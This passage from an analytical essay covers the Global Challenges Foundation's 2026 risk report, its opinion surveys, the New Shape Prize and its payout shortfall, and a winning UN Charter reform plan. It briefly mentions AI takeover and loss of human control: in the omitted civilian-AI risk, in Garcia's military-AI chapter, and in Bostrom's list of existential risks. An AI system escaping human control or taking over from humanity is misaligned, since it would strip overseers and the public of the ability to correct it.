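*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a 2019 study on the foundation's website, took this approach further by mapping the governance of each hazard, mostly using the 2018 edition's categories. It treats pandemics together with biological and chemical weapons because their governance overlaps so much. But a map of institutions doesn't show which gap is the most dangerous, so the foundation would still need some estimate of the risks.

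### The 2026 edition

The foundation released the latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, on 15 December 2025. It opens with an essay on the stability of the planet, followed by a two-page overview and a signed article on each of the five risks. Three staff members wrote the conclusion.

Several authors are close to the foundation. Johan Rockström and David Obura are among its advisers. Both also belong to the Earth Commission, a group of scientists that works out safe limits for the planet, according to the commission's *Commissioners among authors of global risks report*. Wilfred Wan, who wrote the weapons article, works at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The foundation's staff name both the commission and SIPRI as partners. The foundation therefore gave much of the space to people it already worked with, though this doesn't make them wrong.

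The definition of a global catastrophic risk has become looser. In *Launching soon* (2022), the foundation still used the 2016 report's threshold of a tenth of humanity. The web page for the 2026 edition defines the term as an event or process that could threaten the lives of a large part of humanity on several continents. Without a number, it is harder to tell why the report includes or omits a given danger.

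Rockström and his co-author, Fatima Denton, write that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which scientists think the Earth stays stable. The count was five in the 2022 edition and six in the 2024 edition. The count measures pressure on the planet, and crossing one more boundary doesn't correspond to any particular chance of a catastrophe.

Manjana Milkoreit, a researcher at the University of Oslo, explains why tipping points are difficult for politics. Climate agreements rest on the assumption that damage grows gradually with emissions, so governments can adjust as they go. Past a tipping point, an ice sheet or a rainforest keeps changing even if emissions fall. The decisions that set off the change are made within election cycles, but the consequences last for centuries. Melting ice in Greenland can also weaken Atlantic currents, which affects rainfall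 in the Amazon.

Milkoreit wants early-warning systems, representation for future generations in parliaments and courts, and citizens' assemblies that feed into the UN's regular review of climate policy. Obura's article on ecological collapse is more political, blaming a world order in which powerful countries use up the natural resources of weaker ones. He warns against repairing that order without shifting power, and proposes a larger role for poorer countries, along with local projects that protect nature and meet people's needs.

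Wan examines how a conventional war might turn nuclear. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan argues that Moscow might have responded far more violently if it had concluded that the West was using Ukraine to disarm it. Satellites create the same problem, because they serve both conventional and nuclear forces. He recommends hotlines, advance notice of military activity and talks on which actions each side would regard as an escalation.

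The chapter on AI deals with software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, describes several ways in which it could make war more likely or more deadly:

- It works so fast that leaders may feel they have to approve a response before they understand what is happening.
- It can fail in situations unlike those in its training data, or when an enemy feeds it false information.
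- Commanders may trust its recommendations too much, and nobody can easily check how it reached them.
- In nuclear early-warning and command systems, a mistake could lead a country to use its weapons.

Garcia supports these points more with reasoning than with cases, and her article includes no documented incident in which such a system escalated a conflict. She is more specific about diplomacy, noting that the major military powers take part in talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, but that decisions there require consensus. Smaller states have led two summits on responsible military AI. In November 2024, 165 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject and two voted against. None of this has yet produced a binding rule. Garcia proposes that states share more information about their systems, build legal and ethical checks into them from the design stage, and make clear who is responsible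 when the systems cause harm.

The edition has no chapter on pandemics and mentions them only in passing, as when Romana Kofler of the UN's space office cites Covid-19 as a rare disaster with enormous consequences. It also omits supervolcanoes and the possibility that developers lose control of a civilian AI system, which was the danger behind the highest figure in the 2015 report. Garcia worries that humans will lose control over AI, but only in war.

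The foundation gives no reason for these omissions. The closest it comes is a remark in the AI chapter that governments' efforts so far focus mainly on civilian uses. That is a fair reason to draw attention to military uses, but it doesn't show that civilian AI is safe. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the general page on the foundation's website, still lists pandemics and AI among the most pressing risks.

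By the 2015 report's figures, a pandemic that kills two billion people was 500 times more likely than an asteroid impact of comparable effect, so probability can't explain the choice either. A more plausible explanation is that asteroids suit the later report's argument, because they are a global danger for which governments have already agreed what to do.

### An asteroid and an ocean current

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers sent in further observations, and three centres calculated its orbit independently. By 29 January 2025 the chance of an impact was 1.3 percent. Under rules that states had already agreed, anything above 1 percent triggers a warning, so the UN's space office notified all member states. 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria.

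Under a second rule, a group of 20 space agencies considers whether to deflect an asteroid if it is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. The group met, decided that it was too early to plan a mission and kept watching. The chance of impact peaked at 3.1 percent and had dropped to 0.004 percent by 24 February.

The estimated chance of an impact can rise before it falls without anyone having made a mistake. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a long line that includes the Earth. In a simplified case where every point on the line is equally likely, a line 980,000 kilometres long gives a 1.3 percent chance of impact, because the Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. Better observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to 410,000 kilometres and still includes the Earth, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. If it shrinks further and no longer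 includes the Earth, the chance falls to almost nothing.

In the conclusion, staff members Eva Mineur, Anna Möller-Loswick and Anja Olin-Pape compare this with a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that shapes the weather across much of the world. They write that the risk of a collapse is "far higher" and that the consequences would be just as catastrophic for the world, yet no comparable mechanism exists.

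They compare probabilities but give none for the collapse. Szombatfalvy's book at least used experts' estimates for events such as the loss of Greenland's ice. They also understate their case. The asteroid turned out to be about 60 metres across, and by the edition's own scale an object of that size could destroy a city, which is far short of a global catastrophe. Governments therefore have a procedure for a 1 percent chance of losing a city but none for a change that could harm several continents.

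The asteroid rule would be hard to copy, though. Within two months, telescope observations had almost ruled out an impact, but estimates of the chance that the Atlantic currents will collapse depend on climate models and expert judgement, and measurements may not settle the question for decades. If experts already put the chance above 1 percent, a warning at that level would be permanent, and governments would soon learn to ignore it. A few space agencies could try to push an asteroid off course, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. But preventing a collapse of the currents would mean cutting emissions across the world economy.

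Still, the asteroid rule requires very little of governments at first. Someone must tell them about the danger, and experts must look at what could be done. States could agree on something similar for the Atlantic, with a warning triggered by changes in measured currents or a sharp rise in experts' estimates. Milkoreit's early-warning systems are similar, but she doesn't say what should trigger them or who would have to respond. A fixed trigger would also set a level of risk at which governments have to act, which both Szombatfalvy's book and the 2015 report left out.

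### What the opinion surveys asked

The foundation has also paid for surveys of public opinion, starting with one in nine countries that it announced in September 2014 (Global Challenges Foundation, 2014). The results matter for its strategy because it hopes that people who understand the risks will demand better global institutions.

For the 2017 survey, the British polling company ComRes interviewed 8,101 adults aged 18 to 64 between 27 April and 10 May, about a thousand each in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. According to its data tables, ComRes weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender and region. National samples of about a thousand usually have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The survey left out everyone over 64, and the averages across the eight countries give Australia about as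 much weight as China.

Eco-Business (2017) reported that about 84 percent of those interviewed considered climate change a global catastrophic risk. Slightly more said the same of other large-scale environmental damage and of political violence that grows into war. Nearly nine in ten said they would change their standard of living to prevent a future climate catastrophe. But when asked which risks most urgently needed a response, 62 percent chose the use of weapons of mass destruction, 57 percent political violence and 56 percent climate change, according to ComRes' *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017).

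The 84 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks. CleanTechnica's *Global Attitudes To Climate Change Risks Show Increasing Concern* (2017) shows that a survey question about how secure people felt presented global risks as ones that might "affect" a tenth of the world's population, whereas the foundation's reports counted deaths. Heatwaves and poor harvests could easily affect 750 million people but kill only a small fraction of them, so someone could call climate change catastrophic in the survey's sense but not in the reports' sense.

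The finding that mattered most to the founder was that 71 percent wanted a new supranational organisation that could make enforceable decisions on global risks. An anonymous blog post, *Survey majority of people around world* (2017), puts support above 60 percent in every country. It describes the result as support for a "global government", although it also quotes the question's statement that such a body "does not replace national governments".

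In the United States, support had risen from 49 percent in 2014 to 67 percent, according to China Daily (2017). That is a large change for three years, and small differences in question wording or the sample could account for some of it.

Other answers make it harder to interpret the 71 percent who wanted a new organisation. The survey also found that 85 percent wanted to reform the UN so that it could deal with global risks better. At least 56 percent must therefore have wanted both (71 + 85 − 100), and the survey didn't make them choose. Most people also still wanted existing institutions to do more, with 76 percent wanting further action from their national governments and 69 percent from the UN.

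For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli ran a survey experiment in 17 countries to test how much the description of a world government affects support for it. They showed randomly chosen groups different versions of the same proposal, so a clear difference in support must come from the wording. People were more favourable to a world government if it was democratic and dealt only with global problems.

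The foundation's question described a body of this limited kind, so its high figure fits the experiment quite well. The figure does not show support for Szombatfalvy's full plan, in which a neutral force replaces every national army. People who favour "enforceable global decisions" may also be thinking of decisions enforced against other countries. A stricter survey would ask some respondents to imagine that their own country had been outvoted on fuel taxes or disarmament, and compare their answers with those of respondents who had read only the general description.

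ComRes repeated the survey in 2018 with 10,030 adults, adding Russia and Sweden. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, reported that support for supranational decisions was growing. The foundation used a different pollster, Novus, for its survey *Global Catastrophic Risks and International Collaboration* (2020), which again covered ten countries.

If seven in ten people in eight large countries really want a supranational authority, then a lack of public support can't be the main reason none exists, and the foundation would achieve little by persuading more people. But if most of them have barely thought about it, their support could disappear once a government explained what they would have to give up.

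## The New Shape Prize: rules, judging and money

Szombatfalvy had admitted in his book that nobody seemed to have a detailed design for the global institutions he wanted. In November 2016 his foundation offered US$5 million for the best ideas. It called the competition the Global Challenges Prize 2017: A New Shape, which people soon shortened to the New Shape Prize. It was an inducement prize, which a sponsor offers in advance to encourage new work rather than to reward past achievement.

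The foundation's press release, *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016), argued that global governance had grown up after the Second World War and could no longer cope with risks that cross borders. It said that human ingenuity had wiped out diseases and stabilised the hole in the ozone layer, so it might also produce a better way of making decisions. A worldwide contest could reach people in universities, business, law and civil society as well as in government, and could start a debate "at the highest levels". The foundation also promised to promote the winning ideas. Mats Andersson, its vice chairman, said in WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017) that the foundation was "agnostic" about the kind of solution and would welcome either a repair of the present system or a completely new one.

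### What entrants had to design

The foundation wanted a general model for making decisions, not a specific plan for cutting emissions or dismantling warheads. The model had to be able to produce such plans and carry them out, and it had to deal with the five problems then on the foundation's list, including climate change and rapid population growth.

Anyone could enter, alone or in a group, in any of the six official UN languages. According to AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, which reprinted the rules, an entry consisted of a summary of up to 1,000 words, a description of up to 5,500 and an argument of up to 2,750 that the model met seven criteria, including one on preventing war. The argument could therefore average fewer than 400 words per criterion.

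| Criterion | What the model had to do | What that would probably take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core values | Serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of every person | Decision-makers who don't simply bargain for their own countries |
| Decision-making capacity | Reach decisions without crippling delays | Majority votes, with few or no vetoes |
| Effectiveness | Include means of making sure that decisions take effect | Some hold over a government that refuses to comply |
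| Resources and financing | Have enough people and money, paid for fairly | A dependable income and an agreed way of sharing the cost |
| General security | Guarantee international security, keep disputes from growing into war, protect nations and ethnic groups from outside attack, and help them settle internal disputes fairly | Enough power to deter the strongest armies, and a role inside countries |
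| Flexibility | Allow changes to its own structure | An amendment rule that no single state can block |
| Accountability and transparency | Do its job, answer for its actions, and have ways to cancel decisions that go beyond its mandate | An independent court or similar body, and open records |

Besides meeting the seven criteria, a model had to be one that the world could adopt "within the foreseeable future", so major states, the wider international community and a good part of the public had to find it acceptable. The foundation ruled out models that required every state to become a democracy, as Szombatfalvy had in his book.

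### Whether one design could meet every criterion

An effective global body is very hard to make acceptable to major states. If it can enforce its decisions, it can enforce them against the United States, China or Russia, and their governments would have to agree to this in advance. The UN Security Council is a compromise. Its decisions can bind every member state, but each of its five permanent members can veto them. The strongest powers accept the arrangement because they have the veto, but the Council often fails when one of them is involved in the dispute.

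The security criterion is even more demanding, because the foundation asked for a guarantee. Nobody can guarantee peace between nuclear powers without disarming them or confronting them with a stronger force. Szombatfalvy's own plan for a neutral enforcement body would meet this criterion if it worked, but it would have struggled in his competition because no major power has shown any interest in giving up its army.

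Respect for the equal value of all human beings could mean giving countries votes in proportion to their population. India and China would then have more than a third of the votes and the United States about 4 percent. Because the model couldn't require democracy, governments that weren't freely elected would cast many of those votes.

Money raises a similar problem. Abhijit Banerjee, an economist at MIT who had no part in the competition, told WNYC about an idea he called "pie in the sky": he would put 10 percent of the world's GDP into a common fund for climate change, poverty and similar problems.

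Other conflicts are easier to manage. A court that can cancel decisions causes delays if it has to approve them first, but it could review them after they take effect. Designers could also limit the new body's powers to a few subjects, as European Union members do by accepting majority votes in some fields and keeping vetoes in others. Or they could start with a weak body and strengthen it over time, though it would be least able to act in its early years, when today's risks need attention.

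So no design could fully meet every criterion. The foundation told entrants that meeting some criteria could make others harder to meet, and that judges would look closely at how they handled the trade-offs. But it did not weight the criteria in the published rules. A judge who cared most about enforcement and one who cared most about acceptability could both follow the rules and still rank the same two entries in opposite orders.

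### From 2,702 entries to three

The foundation first planned to close registration on 15 February 2017, take entries until 24 May and announce the winners in November. By March it had moved the registration deadline to 31 March and the deadline for entries to 30 September. The awards came in May 2018, six months later than planned.

More than 10,500 people and teams registered, according to an email from the foundation reproduced in OccupySF's *New Shape Prize 2017*. The foundation received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. If every entry had reached the word limit, they would have totaled about 25 million words.

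Ten regional panels read the entries, and a global panel then chose the semi-finalists. Arthur Lyon Dahl, a retired UN environment official and one of the winners, says in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* (2018) that there were about a hundred semi-finalists. Democracy Without Borders, whose director had an entry among them, counted around 60. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists about 60 shortlisted entries, including 17 proposals for UN reform and about 20 new models of global governance. Others concern trade, taxes, patents or the resettlement of refugees, and one bases its strategy on the "quantum genome" of global evolution.

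The 14 finalists were just as varied. They included a Romanian science fiction author who proposed a league of sustainable cities, a Princeton student who proposed a system of clubs, an American lawyer who wanted to use blockchain, and a British scientist whose model was based on insurance. Several finalists proposed something much narrower than a system for governing the world, such as a scheme for tax control or for conditions on patents. These may be good ideas, but it is hard to see how they could guarantee international security. They were still eligible, because the rules allowed smaller awards for new partial solutions.

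Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts Boston, chaired the final jury. According to *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury*, a post on her university's blog McCormack Speaks, the jury had nine members. Dahl names eight, including Anote Tong, a former president of Kiribati; Julia Marton-Lefèvre, who had led the International Union for Conservation of Nature; and the Swedish philosopher Folke Tersman. Most of the eight had worked mainly on the environment or sustainable development. None was chiefly a specialist in war or weapons, although security was one of the seven criteria.

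The jury was originally meant to draw up the shortlist itself from a long list, but it saw only the 14 finalists. Each finalist met the jury in private the day before the New Shape Forum, a conference in Stockholm from 27 to 29 May 2018, and gave a short public presentation on its opening day. More than 200 people attended. In the opening speech, *Global Challenges Foundation New Shape Forum*, Møller (2018), the head of the UN's Geneva office, welcomed the foundation's focus on the shape of global governance. Participants spent the other two days in working groups on reforming existing institutions, building new ones and acting outside traditional politics.

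The jury chose three winning entries. Dahl, Augusto Lopez-Claros and Maja Groff proposed a revised UN Charter, Natalie Samarasinghe proposed opening UN bodies to groups other than states, and Soushiant Zanganehpour proposed public deliberation with the help of AI.

### The missing US$3.2 million

The prize fund was US$5 million and would "be distributed in its entirety", according to *New Shape Prize*, a copy of the rules on the French funding website Fundit. The foundation would divide the money among the shortlisted entries at its own discretion, with at least US$1 million going to "the most distinguished entry or entries".

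At the ceremony the foundation awarded US$600,000 to each of the three winning entries, for a total of US$1.8 million, or 36 percent of the advertised fund. An equal split of the remaining US$3.2 million would have given each of the other 11 finalists about US$290,000.

The awards fit some of the rules but not the promise to distribute the whole fund. The promise of at least US$1 million covered "entry or entries", and three entries together received more than that, although WNYC had told its audience that the best single entry would get the million. The foundation also had discretion over who received how much, but that discretion concerned how to divide the fund, not whether to distribute all of it.

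There is no known public explanation for the difference. Democracy Without Borders noted at the time that the Global Challenges Foundation had originally announced US$5 million, but gave no reason for the change. Dahl writes that the foundation "decided to award" US$1.8 million and doesn't mention the larger sum. In its own history, the foundation calls the contest the world's largest in the social sciences but leaves out the prize money.

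It is also unclear when the foundation changed the amount, or whether it told entrants. In June 2017, less than four months before entries closed, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Want $5m to save the world?* (2017) advertised the full US$5 million in an invitation to an information session in Oxford. McCormack Speaks still gave that figure after the jury had decided.

The shortfall matters most to the people who lost. The full fund would have averaged about US$1,850 per entry, but the foundation paid out only about US$670 per entry. People decided how much work to put in based on the larger figure. The foundation wants governments to keep their commitments to one another, so it should at least have explained why it paid out less than it had promised.

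### Objections to an essay contest

Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the basic idea had promise. His *Rise of the Prize* compares the competition with older ones, such as the British prizes of 1714 for finding a ship's longitude at sea. His main modern example is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered US$10 million for a privately financed spacecraft that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent over US$100 million between them. One succeeded in 2004, and it was clear without expert judgement that it had won.

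The New Shape Prize had no such test. Evanoff argues that even excellent judges make mistakes about unfamiliar and untried ideas, so essay contests "can often produce suspect results and misallocate awards". Some subjectivity was unavoidable because a world constitution can't be tried out before it is judged. Organisers can measure how much this affects the results by having two panels score the same entries separately and publishing how often they agree. They can also ask diplomats from the major powers which parts of a plan their governments would reject. This would test acceptability more directly than an entrant's own 400 words on each criterion.

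Evanoff also thinks that sponsors must take responsibility for the harm their prizes cause, not just credit for the benefits. If a winning plan reordered world politics, some countries would lose by it. Such harm is theoretical so far, since no winning plan has come close to replacing the UN. He recommends wide consultation before, during and after a contest.

Anthony Judge raised a related doubt while the contest was still under way. In *Engaging with any Global Challenge*, an essay on his website Laetus in Praesens, he called the assessors possible "gatekeepers of creativity and innovation". He asked why such a group of experts had not already produced a model without outside help, and whether the choice of assessors had in effect predetermined the result. Given their disagreements, he suspected they might approve only what everyone could tolerate.

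The outcome supports him only in part. One of the winning plans included a directly elected UN assembly and a standing UN force, which is hardly a bland compromise. But two of the three awards went to people who already worked in or around international institutions, while the science fiction author and the student did not win, though this may be because experienced people write better proposals.

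Ivanova's role is a better example of Judge's concern. In March 2017, before the foundation had named any judges, she was an "ambassador" for the prize and told WNYC that the world needed structures "not based solely on nation states". Samarasinghe's winning entry would bring businesses and campaign groups into UN bodies. Many scholars share Ivanova's view, and nothing suggests that it decided the outcome. Still, a contest with no objective test is safer with a chair who hasn't promoted it or publicly favoured a kind of answer.

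Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, a British charity that works on global governance, liked the process much more. His *The Right Question to Save the World?* praises the foundation for asking for institutions instead of a list of solutions, and for setting a realistic time frame without an arbitrary date. He objects to the list of risks, because only five of the 23 existential risks that Nick Bostrom listed in 2002 fit the foundation's categories of environmental damage and political violence. The missing risks include an engineered germ that escapes from a laboratory, a superintelligent AI that takes over from humanity, and the misuse of nanotechnology.

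This objection is stronger because the foundation's own reports had treated AI and engineered pandemics as among the gravest dangers, yet the competition's brief named neither. Entrants did have to explain how their models would handle "emerging" risks, and one shortlisted entry proposed a world agency for advanced technologies and existential risks, so the subject was not off limits. But the examples in a brief influence what people design. A body that negotiates national emission limits deals with governments and has years to work, while one that guards against a laboratory accident needs inspectors, access to private companies and the power to act within days.

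### What research on prizes suggests

Open Philanthropy, the main effective-altruist funder, later commissioned a review of inducement prizes from the research group Rethink Priorities. The review, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), found surprisingly little good evidence. Only one study had tried to establish whether such prizes cause more innovation. It covered nearly 2,000 awards by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, and in one version of the analysis each extra medal was associated with an 8 percent rise in patents. The reviewers trusted the direction of the effect but doubted that they could learn much about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery. The study is even less informative about plans for world government, because it counted patents and such plans are not patented.

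A study of a 2005 American contest for driverless vehicles found that, over the next ten years, participants worked with 31 percent more co-authors a year than comparable researchers who had not taken part. This is closer to what the foundation could reasonably hope for, since it brought together people in Stockholm who might keep working with one another.

The usual advice is to offer a prize when the goal is clear but the way to reach it isn't, or when the market gives people too little reason to work on a problem. The New Shape Prize fits the second condition very well, because nobody can profit from improving the Security Council. It fits the first badly, because although the foundation knew which risks it wanted to reduce, it could not define success beyond seven criteria that are in tension with one another.

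According to a reader's comment on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a contest can reward whoever first reaches a fixed target or whoever has done best by a fixed deadline. The deadline version doesn't need as exact a goal, but the sponsor may get no satisfactory entry, so it can reserve the right to keep part of the money. The foundation instead promised to pay out all the prize money, and it has not said that it found the entries inadequate.

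Other findings support the decision to open the contest to everybody. Rethink Priorities describes a study of 10,000 software contests in which having more competitors made each one try less hard but improved the results on very uncertain problems. In another study, of 166 scientific challenges, people were more likely to solve problems from outside their own field. The case for three equal awards is weaker. In an experiment with 184 participants, a single prize produced more original software than several smaller ones, although software is far easier to judge than institutions.

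The amount of prize money seems to matter less than sponsors assume. The reviewers found only a weak link between the size of a prize and the work it produced, and thought prestige was usually the stronger motive. The foundation might therefore have attracted many of the same entries with an honest offer of US$1.8 million.

Prizes also take a lot of work from entrants. If each New Shape entry took only two weeks of full-time effort, the entrants together put in more than a hundred working years. Zorina Khan, an economic historian whose work the reviewers discuss, regards the losers' effort in most contests as a net loss to society. The reviewers think this is too general, because losers learn things and can use their work elsewhere. The foundation reduced the waste by publishing dozens of the shortlisted entries. Khan also found that many historical prizes had opaque judging and arbitrary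 decisions, and that sponsors never awarded most of the prizes they offered.

Contests can also be expensive to run. *Dump The Prizes*, published by the Mulago Foundation, itself a grantmaker, gives the example of a prize-giver that spends twice as much on staff as on prizes, while ordinary grantmakers' staff costs are about a fifth of what they give away. Mulago calls this ten times more expensive, which is true only of the overhead. Each dollar awarded costs the prize-giver US$3 in total and an ordinary grantmaker US$1.20, so the prize-giver's total cost is two and a half times as high. The Global Challenges Foundation's public account of the New Shape Prize gives no running costs, but they must have been considerable, given the ten regional panels, worldwide publicity and three-day conference.

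The evidence has improved little since 2022. Challenge Works (2026), in a guide to ten important papers on prizes, still finds few convincing studies of whether innovations would have happened without a prize. It warns that sponsors damage a contest's legitimacy if they change its terms too often. It reports that prizes often do most of their good through side effects, such as new networks, changes in policy and public attention, even when nobody reaches the original goal. Challenge Works has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the study of driverless vehicles.

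A prize for a design also doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt it. British sweeps went on sending boys up chimneys for decades after the extendable brush existed, and the practice ended only after Parliament passed an effective law in 1875. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026) instead credits an 1802 contest with ending the practice, because it led to the brush. The foundation's three winners had no parliament that could enact their designs, and the major states whose consent they needed had taken no part in choosing the winners.

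## The three winning plans for global governance

The three winning plans differ most in how they treat national governments. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff would put a world legislature above them. Natalie Samarasinghe would give companies, campaign groups and young people half the seats in UN agencies. Soushiant Zanganehpour would mostly bypass governments, using online tools that let citizens draft and vote on policies.

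### A United Nations that can make law

Lopez-Claros is an economist and Groff is an international lawyer. They and Dahl would keep the UN but rewrite its Charter, its 1945 founding treaty. Parts of their design come from *World Peace Through World Law*, a revised Charter that two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, worked out in the 1950s and 1960s.

The General Assembly now gives each country one vote and mostly passes recommendations. In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl propose letting it pass binding laws on peace, security and the global environment. The new Charter would list these powers and those that stay with states. The Assembly could take on more powers over time, with a review every five years.

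Each country's number of seats would depend on its population band. China, India and the United States would have 40 each, the next five countries 20 each, and so on down to one for each of the 40 smallest, for a total of 758. National parliaments would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would choose half of them for the next eight years and all of them after that.

The last stage fits awkwardly with the prize rules, which excluded models that required every state to become a democracy. China could keep its own system of government under this plan, but after 16 years it would have to let its people elect 40 members of a world parliament.

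A second chamber would consist of campaigners for causes such as human rights or the environment, drawn from accredited non-governmental organisations (NGOs). At first it would only advise, so states could set it up without changing the Charter. Later it would become the second house of the legislature.

An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council. China, India and the United States would have permanent seats, the next 16 largest countries would rotate through eight seats, and the Assembly would elect the other 13 members from the remaining countries. No country would have a veto. An important decision would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. China, India and the United States could therefore block a decision with the support of one more of the eight most populous members.

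Britain and France would lose the most. Each would give up its permanent seat and veto, and would have five of the Assembly's 758 seats and no reserved place on the Council. Russia would do slightly better, with ten Assembly seats and a place on the Council about half the time.

Under the plan, the International Court of Justice could hear any legal dispute between UN members, even without their consent. Only 71 states had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction when the plan was written. The plan would also add a human rights tribunal and a bill of rights limiting what the UN itself may do to people. If a government ignored a judgment, the Assembly could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, send in the UN's own troops.

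This force would have between 500,000 and one million full-time volunteers, plus a reserve of up to 2.4 million. To keep any country from controlling it, no nationality could make up more than 3 percent of the personnel, and the eight most populous countries would host no bases. The authors estimate that 800,000 troops might cost US$70 billion a year, about 4 percent of the world's military spending in 2016. Countries would meanwhile disarm in step over ten years, keeping only what they needed for self-defence.

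Governments would pay by automatically passing on a fixed share of their sales taxes, much as European Union members do with value-added tax. Every 0.1 percent of world GDP would have raised US$75.5 billion in 2016. The force alone would use more than nine-tenths of that.

### Sovereignty and the consent of the great powers

The permanent members of the Security Council must agree to any change to the Charter, and this change would remove their veto. If they refuse, Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggest as a fallback that most of the world's states could found a new organisation without them, as the International Criminal Court was founded without the United States, China or Russia.

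The comparison with the court is weak. A criminal court can do useful work by trying people from the countries that join, but a system of collective security that leaves out the largest armies doesn't protect anyone from those armies. The authors' later draft of a new Charter makes this problem worse. If a state stays outside the new UN and refuses to follow its disarmament plan, the Assembly must decide on measures to carry out the plan in that state's territory. Read literally, this would make the new UN responsible for disarming the United States if that country declined to join and refused to follow the plan.

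The authors respond to the charge of unrealism with a historical example. In 1938 a European Union was unthinkable, but in 1951 six countries, including France and West Germany, signed the treaty for its forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community. The authors argue that what is impossible now may become possible after a severe crisis. In the concluding chapter of their later book, *Bridging the Governance Gap*, they acknowledge the sceptics' reading of this history, which is that the great advances in cooperation in the twentieth century came after world wars and did nothing to prevent them.

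That argument is uncomfortable in a competition about preventing catastrophes, because if only a disaster can produce the institutions, they will come too late to prevent it. A worked-out plan could still be useful, since governments that rebuild in a hurry tend to use whatever designs exist. In a longer paper with the same title as the entry, Dahl, Groff and Lopez-Claros say that planners should prepare both for reform by agreement and for reconstruction after a calamity.

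Their main reply on sovereignty, in the same paper, is that governments have already lost much of the control that the word implies. No state can manage the world's financial system or its climate alone, so a government regains some influence over such matters by joining in binding decisions.

This argument is convincing for a country like Sweden, which has little say over what large economies emit. It is less convincing for the United States or China, which can often get what they want through direct bargaining. It also applies much better to economic rules than to military ones. A government that loses a vote on emissions has to pay for a policy it didn't want, but one that has disarmed and then loses a vote on its security may be unable to recover.

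### How much should a country's vote count?

In 2020 the three authors expanded their entry into a book, in which they replaced the population bands with a formula. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The General Assembly*, adapted it from the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg. A country's share of the vote is the average of three percentages:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the country's share of the world's population and C is its share of the world economy. M is an equal share for every member, 100/193 or about 0.518 percent, which is what each country has now. For China, the result is (18.515 + 16.947 + 0.518) / 3, or 11.99 percent. For Nauru, a Pacific island with about 13,000 people, P and C both round to zero, so the result is 0.518 / 3, or 0.17 percent.

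The figures below come from the book's annex, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, except for the last column, which gives each country's share of the 758 seats in the original entry.

| Country | Population (P), % | Economy (C), % | Vote share in the book (W), % | Seat share in the prize entry, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 18.515 | 16.947 | 11.99 | 5.28 |
| United States | 4.350 | 19.981 | 8.28 | 5.28 |
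| India | 17.885 | 5.404 | 7.94 | 5.28 |
| United Kingdom | 0.882 | 2.817 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| Sweden | 0.134 | 0.545 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nauru | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

China has over 106,000 times as many people as Nauru but would have 69 times its voting weight. Each Nauruan would still count for about 1,500 times as much as each Chinese citizen, though that is far less lopsided than under one country, one vote.

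The measure of the economy is the average of GDP at market exchange rates and GDP adjusted for local prices. The adjustment helps poorer countries, where prices are lower. The average Indian income in 2017 was US$1,976 at the market rate but US$7,194 after adjustment.

The authors had opposed any use of GDP, warning in a note in their prize entry that it would make the Assembly top-heavy and give China and the United States a very large share. The book's formula has both effects. Blocking a decision that needed a two-thirds majority would take at least 12 countries with the entry's seats, but six could do it with the book's shares: China, the United States, India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil.

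They discuss several objections to their own formula. They accept that some would call it "fundamentally unjust" that the formula gives the rich a bigger voice because they are rich. The formula also rewards a country whose population or output grows faster than the rest of the world's, which is an odd incentive in a plan to protect the environment. They describe the formula as transitional, for use until statisticians have better measures of welfare and sustainability, and defend it as a balance between conflicting principles.

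*Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations*, from Lopez-Claros's Global Governance Forum, offers a further argument for weighted votes. With a single vote, a government speaks for everybody in the country. If Brazil had a dozen representatives, the paper argues, people from the Amazon could disagree with people from the capital. This benefit depends on elections, since a government that picks all its representatives will probably pick ones who agree with it.

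The harder problem is that most countries would lose influence. A country gains from the formula only if its shares of population and the economy add up to more than 1.036 percent, twice the equal share. By the figures in the annex, 33 countries would gain and 160, including Sweden, would lose. Changing the Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of the members, or 129. Even if all 33 countries that would gain voted in favor, at least 96 others would have to vote to reduce their own influence.

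Lopez-Claros and colleagues included the equal share partly to win over these countries, and would offer the formula in a package that also brings the rule of law and lower military spending. A small country might well accept, since a smaller vote on binding laws could be worth more than its current vote on recommendations. But it would have to trust the big countries to obey those laws too. Lopez-Claros and Dahl have kept working on the idea, most recently in the Global Governance Forum's *Second UN Charter* (2026), a new draft by a larger group.

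### A UN that gives its work away

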